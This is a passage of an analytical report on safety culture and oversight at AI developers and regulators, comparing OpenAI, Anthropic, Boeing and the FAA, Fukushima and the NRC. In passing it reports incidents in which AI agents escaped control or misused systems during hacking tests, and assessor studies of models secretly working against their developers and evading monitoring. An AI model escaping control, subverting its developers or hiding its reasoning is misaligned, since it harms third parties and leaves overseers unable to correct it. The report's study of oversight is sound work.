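Anthropic also suspended external tests of its models' hacking skills and some of its training after incidents involving those models. According to the Indian Express, the incidents that Anthropic and Meta reported were smaller in scale than OpenAI's. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause development, so the suspensions show that a company can halt particular activities without such a promise, though they were much narrower than the pause described in the old policy.

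While a company suspends testing by outside evaluators, it loses their evidence about how dangerous a model is. If Heron's developer suspended its hacking tests after an accident, it would remove the risk of an agent escaping during a test, but the safety committee would know less about Heron when it met to discuss the release. The suspension would make the company safer overall only if it also delayed the decisions that depend on the missing results.

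Tucker and colleagues are suspicious of how developers report such incidents. They argue that when one company admits to losing control of an agent, its competitors hurry to describe similar failures, which makes everyone's models sound more powerful. Suspending work could have the same effect. But a suspension, unlike a press release, delays work and costs money, so it gives some indication of how seriously managers took the problem. That indication is weaker when a company's main rival has also stopped, because the company then falls less far behind. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for part of that summer.

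### Whether culture explains the outcomes

Among these cases, the Hugging Face incident most clearly shows information failing to reach someone who could act on it. The responders on 27 June knew enough to stop the test but advised against stopping it. On 5 July, leaders had the power to keep it stopped but lacked the information they needed. By contrast, the leaders who decided on the July reorganisation presumably knew their own plans, but it is unclear whether bad news will reach them more easily afterwards.

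Written rules determined little about how safety decisions were made. OpenAI had an incident response plan before July, and afterwards promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run. No published threshold required the company to move its safety staff or specified where to put them. GPT-5.6 was delayed while officials developed the framework they meant to apply.

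Competition could partly explain why OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within two days in July. But OpenAI ran the tests partly to find out which safeguards its models needed, so a longer pause would have delayed safety work too. The pressure to resume may therefore have come from people who considered themselves cautious.

OpenAI's own monitoring flagged the problem on 19 July, and staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face, so publicity does not explain how the company detected it. Publicity better explains how open OpenAI was afterwards. By the time the company understood what its agents had done, the victim had gone public and notified law enforcement, so silence would have been risky. The law did not clearly require the announcement. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary, so he could not be sure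 this one was unprecedented.

The best evidence on culture may come from comparing two of OpenAI's own decisions. On 27 June, its staff found agents misusing an internal system and advised that the test continue. After the incident on 20 September, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Shared assumptions normally change slowly, and most of the employees were presumably the same. The new rules on pausing, the greater abilities of the newer models and the memory of a very public failure could each account for the difference. Schein's view of crises suggests that the memory of the failure would have a lasting effect. A fairer test will come when staff receive an ambiguous warning close to a launch date, after the publicity has faded.

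## What staff and outside assessors report from inside

The public learns about the habits behind safety decisions at AI developers mostly from former employees, the few current employees who speak publicly, and outside assessors whom companies let in.

### Jan Leike's complaint about computing power

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week and said it would spread the work across its research groups. Fortune (2024) reports that Leike ended by asking his remaining colleagues to change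 the culture.

Leike knew first-hand how many chips his team could use, and OpenAI could have answered him with its allocation records. He was in a weaker position to judge whether the whole company put products before safety, because he had long disagreed with its leaders. Still, Schein counted spending among the main ways leaders teach their assumptions. If OpenAI broke its promise of chips, staff would have learned more from that than from any statement about safety, even if the cause was a shortage affecting every team.

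Transformer counted eight safety-minded employees who had recently left. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity in OpenAI so he could criticise it later. The following month, current and former employees published an open letter about the lack of protection for whistleblowers. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their warning that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

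According to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators in OpenAI's own inquiry into Altman's dismissal. Altman was already back in charge, so anyone who gave evidence against him risked his learning of it. The inquiry may therefore have missed evidence from the people who most feared the consequences of giving it.

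### David Robinson and twelve launches

David Robinson could compare many more decisions than Leike could. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. On 3 October 2026, the week he resigned, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he was neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his job was to explain the technical teams' work to outsiders. He could see how OpenAI turned test results into public reports, but was less able to judge whether a test had measured the right thing.

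He mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* describes as releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards when problems emerge. In WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said the approach had worked well for chatbots but that agents acting in the world need far more care. He pointed to aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because there are other checks. At Heron's developer, that principle would mean a second person reads the engineer's odd result before her label for it becomes final.

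Mowshowitz quotes Robinson as writing that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could disprove that by naming one, but his explanation is harder to test. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he thought the moment called for a humility that "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". If he is right, people who have succeeded this way will see little reason to write down what they do not know.

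The essay set off an argument about iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, regretted having helped to spread the idea. A current employee who posts as "roon" called the approach a massive success, arguing that if models have now become too dangerous to scale up much further, OpenAI will have learned that by deploying them. Brundage replied that he accepted learning from real use but objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knew about, which gets them out sooner without teaching anyone anything. A decision record would show which kind of release the company had made, because it would list the flaws staff had found beforehand.

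Joshua Achiam, who had worked with Robinson and left OpenAI in July, agreed that safety practices from other fields were not well enough established in AI. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both that September, but neither step addresses the point about missing expertise.

Robinson felt he should have stayed at OpenAI and fought for a different way of thinking, but found this next to impossible because everything moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. A promise not to punish critics would not fix the lack of time he described.

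### Three dismissals and two accounts

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closer to the technical decisions than Robinson. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni tested models for unintended aims and had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. All three cared about monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's reasoning from the steps it writes down.

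The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. About a week later, managers called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. All three and Greenblatt deny leaking secrets.

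The researchers say that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. The table lists what they say they heard. It draws on the Journal's report, their letter and the posts collected in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason given, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
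| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and asked OpenAI to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (note reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but disclosed no specifics.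 OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for such use, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

Email logs would probably show whether Wang opened the executive's messages once or many times. The Signal chats are harder to check because messages that have disappeared can't be used as evidence for or against the sender. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone, but they also prevent an employer from checking an innocent explanation.

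### How unclear rules deter voice

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee. The three argued that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, everyone still at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed, and some would avoid conversations that the company had never meant to forbid.

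In an invented case, the engineer at Heron's developer wants to show her odd result to an outside tester who might understand it. She values the help at 1 and her job at 50, so she will ask only if she thinks the chance of dismissal is below 1 in 50, or 2 per cent. If a written rule forbids sharing the model's design but permits sharing test results, she asks. If the rule is vague and she puts the risk at 5 per cent, she keeps quiet, even though the conversation is allowed. Staff may therefore be more willing to speak up under a strict rule they understand than under a lenient one they find unclear.

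It is less certain that OpenAI's rules were unclear. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, while the company called its policies clear. Both may be right, since a general ban on sharing secrets can be clear but leave open what employees may tell an investigator the company has invited in. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the policy as it stood that summer, without revealing anything private about the three.

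OpenAI has secrets worth protecting, because it cannot take back a model's design once a rival has it. A leak can also harm safety. The three fired researchers complained that The Information's article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that people cannot monitor. In a post quoted by the Chinese technology outlet Ifanr, Achiam accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information the three had mishandled. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, acknowledged that the company might have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. Those reasons do not explain why it would give the three nothing in writing, unless it expected them to sue.

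The evidence that the dismissals silenced anyone is thin. Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute and was reporting what others had told him. Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They may have been afraid, believed the company, or thought it wrong to discuss a colleague's dismissal in public.

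At least before October, OpenAI tolerated outspoken statements from its staff. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Both statements support the company's claim that it did not punish speech, but they are equally consistent with the letter's claim that the norms then changed. A count of the concerns staff logged before and after 1 October would be better evidence than either statement.

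Earlier dismissals at OpenAI were also disputed. The company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his account that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Early in 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and that she called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI may have been right every time, but an employee wondering whether to object still sees that several people who objected, or who worked closely with outsiders, lost their jobs for reasons she cannot check.

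### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Safety researchers have left other developers too. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that the world was in peril, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), published on the minor website Intelligibberish, quotes him as writing that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma saw the same pressures in himself and in society at large, so his remark is weak evidence of how Anthropic makes any particular decision. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, had been shaken by METR's report on OpenAI's agents. He warned more about the danger of the technology than about Anthropic's habits.

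Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a US military contract that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He told Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that people well known within Google for caring about ethics had largely failed to act. Turner saw no action from these colleagues, but he may not have known whether they had objected in private, accepted the contract, or kept quiet to save their influence for something else.

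Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the most detailed account of anyone who stayed. In a public reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, he listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, and he thought this delay had used up much of a lead of several months. Its filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate requests that competitors advertise looser ones. Amodei also conceded that Anthropic had made mistakes, including in its dealings with Congress. Outsiders can check the dates and the filters but not his reasons, and he chose which decisions to list while defending his own record.

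Mowshowitz, who talks to staff at several developers, found a greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical employees than elsewhere. He also met people there who expected to muddle through because they were better at operations than their rivals. Both impressions depend on whom he met, but they suggest a single verdict on a company's culture can hide large differences between its teams.

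### What embedded assessors may see and publish

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whom a developer gives nearly the same access as an employee. Embedded assessors can compare staff accounts with the developer's records, which few journalists can do. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded assessors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff hardware, office space and internal tools. It said its employees should share information with them, except for categories it thinks are likely to leak, such as model architectures. Employees may assume they can discuss a subject with METR unless it is on the list of exceptions.

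On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish results. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

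Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging platform (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

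Three arrangements have terms that can be compared directly. In the first, a pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI, as The Straits Times described in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The second was METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which Scripps News reported on. For the third, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

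| | OpenAI pilot, July to August 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal code and documents, under escort, on OpenAI's devices | About 11 weeks of internal data | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, for a team of six over four months |
| Staff | Some technical staff | Interviews with employees | Approved employees; others only once OpenAI is involved |
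| Publication | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | Two reports | Two reports |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove sensitive information | Anthropic removed details about what was driving the speed-up | OpenAI may remove confidential material, but not because it is unfavourable |
| Disputes | Assessors could not disclose the redactions on their own | METR said publicly that the redactions limited its estimates | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

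Apollo's terms on redaction are better than the pilot's because readers will at least learn when something important is missing. Its terms on interviews are restrictive, since Apollo cannot publish anything based on what an employee says unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined.

Suppose a similar agreement covered Heron's developer, and the test engineer told an assessor that her manager had asked her in the corridor to file the odd result as a bug. No document would confirm this, so the company would have to confirm a story that embarrassed it, or the assessor could report only that the company had refused to confirm it. The rule protects companies from gossip and honest mistakes, which is reasonable when the subject is a training run, but it works badly for culture, much of which exists only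 in what people say to one another. The engineer would also need to be on the approved list or tell the company first that she wanted to talk to the assessor.

The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang feared employees would be too frightened to be frank with assessors. She and her two colleagues had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Apollo's published terms partly do this, but they are more restrictive than the three had hoped.

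METR's study shows how much a company can influence a report without choosing its conclusion. METR, which described its access as unprecedented, had seen both the public and the private versions of an Anthropic risk report. It could therefore tell readers that the public version understated how much the company's progress was speeding up, which no one with only that version could have known. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is a serious safety argument, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and readers cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

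Assessors also depend on developers to invite them back. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it could not do them without the access and model use that developers supply. The Journal reports that the scope of METR's Hugging Face inquiry caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. What an assessor sees of a company therefore depends partly on which employees prevail in internal disagreements, which the assessor may never learn about.

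### Who can answer which question

Former employees can establish that a particular event happened, such as the company failing to provide chips it had promised, but they are not a representative sample of the staff. In a company of 1,000 people, 100 might think the safety culture is broken. If 20 of them resign in a year, along with 18 of the other 900, critics make up more than half of the leavers but only a tenth of the original staff.

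Counting resignations does not remove this bias. Gizmodo lists several safety leaders who left OpenAI between May 2024 and July 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds OpenAI's head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. The Axios article also reports a change in the leadership of OpenAI's revenue organisation. Showing that safety staff left for reasons specific to them would require comparing their departure rate with those of other departments.

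Current employees know what is normal at their company now, but they risk losing salaries, shares and friendships if they speak out, and some believe they can do more good by staying. They may speak more readily as a group. According to the three researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development. That is better evidence of widespread worry than any single resignation, but the signatories were asking the government to act, and the petition did not cover how their own managers treat warnings.

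Assessors could follow a test result through the company's records to find out whether a warning reached the person who made the decision, but OpenAI has not yet asked them to. The four claims that Apollo will assess are all about models: whether training encouraged them to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. None of the claims covers who read the evidence, who objected, or whether Altman's known preference changed a recommendation before the Safety Advisory Group saw it.

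## How regulators divide safety decisions with the companies they oversee

None of the outside assessors at OpenAI or Anthropic can order the company to hold back a model. A regulator may have that power, but it usually depends on the company for evidence, and sometimes for the people who judge it. Inquiries into Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear accident examined this dependence in far more detail than anyone has yet done for AI.

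### Boeing employees who certified for the government

An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The law lets the agency delegate much of the checking. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to pick its own employees to inspect, test and approve parts of its aircraft on the agency's behalf.

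The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA delegated some safety decisions to Boeing employees. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had to show that its design met the safety standards, and the FAA had to find that it did. A Boeing employee known as an authorised representative could make that finding for the FAA. This separates proposing from approving, as Fama and Jensen advised, but Boeing paid both the employees who proposed the design and the representative who approved it.

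Before the FAA fully introduced the system in 2009, it appointed such representatives individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Afterwards Boeing appointed and managed them, and its managers and advisers passed information between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. The change saved the specialists' time but took away an easy way for representatives to mention a worry. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought the new system lacked that check.

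In 2013 the FAA delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers, six of them senior, to supervise some 1,500 Boeing representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer. The engineers also had certification work of their own.

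The FAA had meant to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own staff. At first it kept the safety documents for MCAS, new software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Later it delegated those documents too. Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016 without repeating several of its tests. According to the inspector general's audit *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The committee's staff thought FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have seen that the software could overpower other flight controls.

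The FAA kept formal authority throughout, since only it could issue the certificate, but Boeing gained most of the real authority because the FAA seldom knew enough to disagree. Aghion and Tirole's model has a single superior, whereas authorised representatives answered to both Boeing, which set their pay, and the FAA, which had different aims.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules. A draft FAA review, begun after the first crash and never finished, found that what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS complied with its regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the regulatory system was flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. Similarly, an AI company could follow every step of a frontier safety framework and still release a dangerous model, particularly if the company wrote the steps.

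### Who felt the pressure

In November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure. More than 520 took part, and 39 per cent of those who answered had perceived such pressure, 80 per cent of them more than once. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the other representatives had felt any, about 200 of the 1,500 representatives had, which is more than one in eight.

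Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed to Congress that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood how to report such pressure. That is compatible with the survey's other results, because people can know how to report a problem and still decide not to. Twenty-nine per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

The FAA's own staff described pressure too. In 2019 and 2020, 1,814 of the 7,147 people in its aviation safety organisation answered a survey. Of those, 69 per cent said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49 per cent did not report concerns because they believed nobody would address them. The two groups overlap, so some people may have had no fear of speaking up but seen no point in it. In the division that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent thought outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. One employee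 wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, three unions representing FAA employees objected in writing to managers about a planned reorganisation. They said the office overseeing Boeing was concentrating on the company's certification needs and devoting few resources to oversight. They also warned that audits months or years after approval were unlikely to catch an unsafe design. The FAA went ahead with the reorganisation that July.

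Speaking up also failed inside Boeing. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, had urged the company to halt production because staff were exhausted and defects were mounting. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, then to every member of the board. No director replied, and the second aircraft crashed less than three weeks after his first letter to them. The committee found no evidence that the factory's problems caused either crash, so an investigation by the directors might not have prevented the second one. Pierson also wrote to the FAA, which took five months to interview him, and only after members of Congress had publicly pressed the agency's head.

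### What the 2024 panel found at Boeing

In 2020, Congress required an expert panel to review manufacturers with this kind of delegated authority. The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, held over 250 interviews and considered seven surveys. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* contains the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

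Boeing had by then separated the representatives' organisation from its design engineers and business units. The panel judged that this reduced the opportunities to interfere or retaliate but did not remove them. Managers could still punish a representative through salary or the ranking that determines who is laid off first. Some engineers had hardly met their new supervisors and in practice still answered to the old ones. A representative's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, could also take part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA.

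The panel found that employees were confused by Boeing's several systems for reporting danger and doubted that the main one, Speak Up, kept them anonymous. Most preferred to tell their managers. That can work well, but the panel could not confirm that managers handled these concerns systematically or that the concerns reached the company's safety records. In some cases, a manager might have to investigate a report from within his own chain of command. If Heron's developer worked this way, the engineer could tell her manager about the odd test result and feel that she had done her duty without giving the release committee a written record.

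Boeing asked its staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw the company pay attention to speaking and little or none to seeking and listening. Boeing asked few questions of the panel itself, although its members had offered to share their experience of running safety programmes elsewhere.

Boeing also kept poor records of changes to its own rules. It revised its main safety management manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the change only as "Major Rewrite", so employees could not tell from the record which duties had changed or why. Product safety made up about 4 per cent of the 2022 annual bonus award that the panel examined. Schein would have expected staff to notice what the rest of the award was for. The figure does not measure how much executives cared about safety, however, and Boeing also required safety training for a separate long-term award.

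These findings come mostly from interviews and documents, and the panel did not examine a second manufacturer for comparison. The panel also expected Boeing to prove that the reforms to the representatives' organisation were working. Boeing supplied no measurements when asked, so the panel could not tell what the reforms had achieved, and it treated the lack of measurements as a failing in itself.

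In interviews, FAA staff described cases where their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's representatives, without consulting either. The panel did not say how often this happened. But it is the worst case for delegation, because managers at both organisations set aside a decision that both groups of checkers had reached. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed point, though they could still overrule it.

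In September 2024 the FAA announced in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. A month later the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that the FAA still had difficulty handling allegations of undue pressure at Boeing.

### Fukushima and the argument about Japanese culture

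In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission of ten people from outside the industry, including a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident. It held 900 hours of hearings. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports the commission's finding that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The commission blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. beSpacific's *Report* quotes it as tracing the accident to organisational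 and regulatory systems that supported faulty reasons for decisions, rather than to any individual's competence.

The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* describes how regulators told nuclear operators that they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power, then asked the operators to write the justification. Someone who later read only the justification could not have learned that the regulators had decided first, or that the operators had written it.

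The foreword to the English edition added a different explanation. In it the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan", whose fundamental causes were obedience, reluctance to question authority and "groupism". He wrote that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. In *Re*, a post to a forum on Japanese politics, Katz (2012) pointed out that the Japanese foreword described regulatory capture instead, and asked why foreigners and Japanese readers had received different accounts. The English edition identifies the Japanese one as the official version.

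In *Stop blaming Fukushima on Japan's culture* (2012), Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, rejected the cultural explanation for the disaster. He granted that people inside Japan's nuclear industry shared a culture, but saw the same habits in the American banks behind the 2008 financial crisis. The commission had described a mindset that put the organisation's benefit before the public's. If that was Japanese culture, he wrote, "then we are all Japanese". He also objected that nobody has to take responsibility if culture explains behaviour. A Bloomberg editorial, quoted alongside him in *Western media*, criticised the commission for calling the disaster man-made without identifying who had failed.

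*My time in Japan's closed nuclear village* (Clark, 2012) offers some support for Kurokawa. Gregory Clark sat on Japan's nuclear safety committees for three years and repeatedly heard members say that serious accidents happened in countries that were less thorough than Japan. He called this attitude a "made-in-Japan complacency". But overconfidence based on a good record is not unique to Japan. In May 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head reminded foreign regulators that American airlines had flown 90 million flights with one death.

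The House committee's staff also applied the term "regulatory capture" to the FAA. The United States and Japan have quite different national cultures on Hofstede's scales, yet investigators in both countries described a regulator that relied too heavily on the company it oversaw. Two cases cannot rule out an influence of national culture, which may affect whether and how a junior official objects. But they suggest looking first at things a government can change, such as who employs the inspectors and who writes the justification.

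### A formal right to disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has written procedures for employees who think it is making a mistake. Employees can file a non-concurrence if they disagree with a document that managers have not yet signed. The objection and the managers' reply then stay with the document. Employees can also challenge an established decision by filing a differing professional opinion.

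The second procedure, set out in the NRC's Management Directive 10.159, starts with a written statement of the decision in dispute, the employee's view and the possible consequences. A panel of three reviews it. The employee may propose people for one of the three places, so that management does not choose the whole panel. Filing an opinion does not shut down a reactor, but a senior manager must decide the case with the panel's advice and answer in writing. The employee can appeal to a higher official.

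Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that important equipment could survive shaking from newly studied faults nearby. The NRC rejected his view, his appeal failed in 2014, and the plant kept running. The NRC then published the file, so anyone could compare his argument with the agency's answer. Nobody can do the same for the advice that let OpenAI's hacking test continue on 27 June.

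Some employees have found the internal route inadequate. In 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned their own agency as private citizens, asking it to make owners fix a weakness in their reactors' electrical systems. The petition can be read as a sign of a healthy agency, whose experts dared to object publicly, or of an unhealthy one that had not listened to them in private, and both readings may be right.

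A dissent procedure like the NRC's would have given the FAA's oversight team a way to respond when managers bypassed it to make an agreement with Boeing. It would have helped less with MCAS, because staff could not have filed a dissent about a design they had not been told about.

### What AI regulators may receive, question and stop

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks meet those criteria.

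The company must then justify its judgement to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders contributed. This is close to a decision record, though the code does not expressly require the company to report who objected. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases shortly afterwards, so the company does not need the AI Office's approval before release.

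The code also divides responsibility inside the company. It requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance, for example through internal audit. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. OpenAI placed its safety staff under a vice-president of research and safety, which fits that rule only if another executive does the monitoring.

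Signatories also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. In the code's examples of such a culture, staff can challenge decisions, they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and people use reporting channels and managers act on the reports. These are only examples, so a company does not have to run such a survey.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that includes their internal governance and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. Whoever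 raises a concern must receive monthly updates, whereas people who submitted reports at Boeing often never learned the outcome. The developer must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

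In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| | Who receives documents | Who can question them | Who can stop a model |
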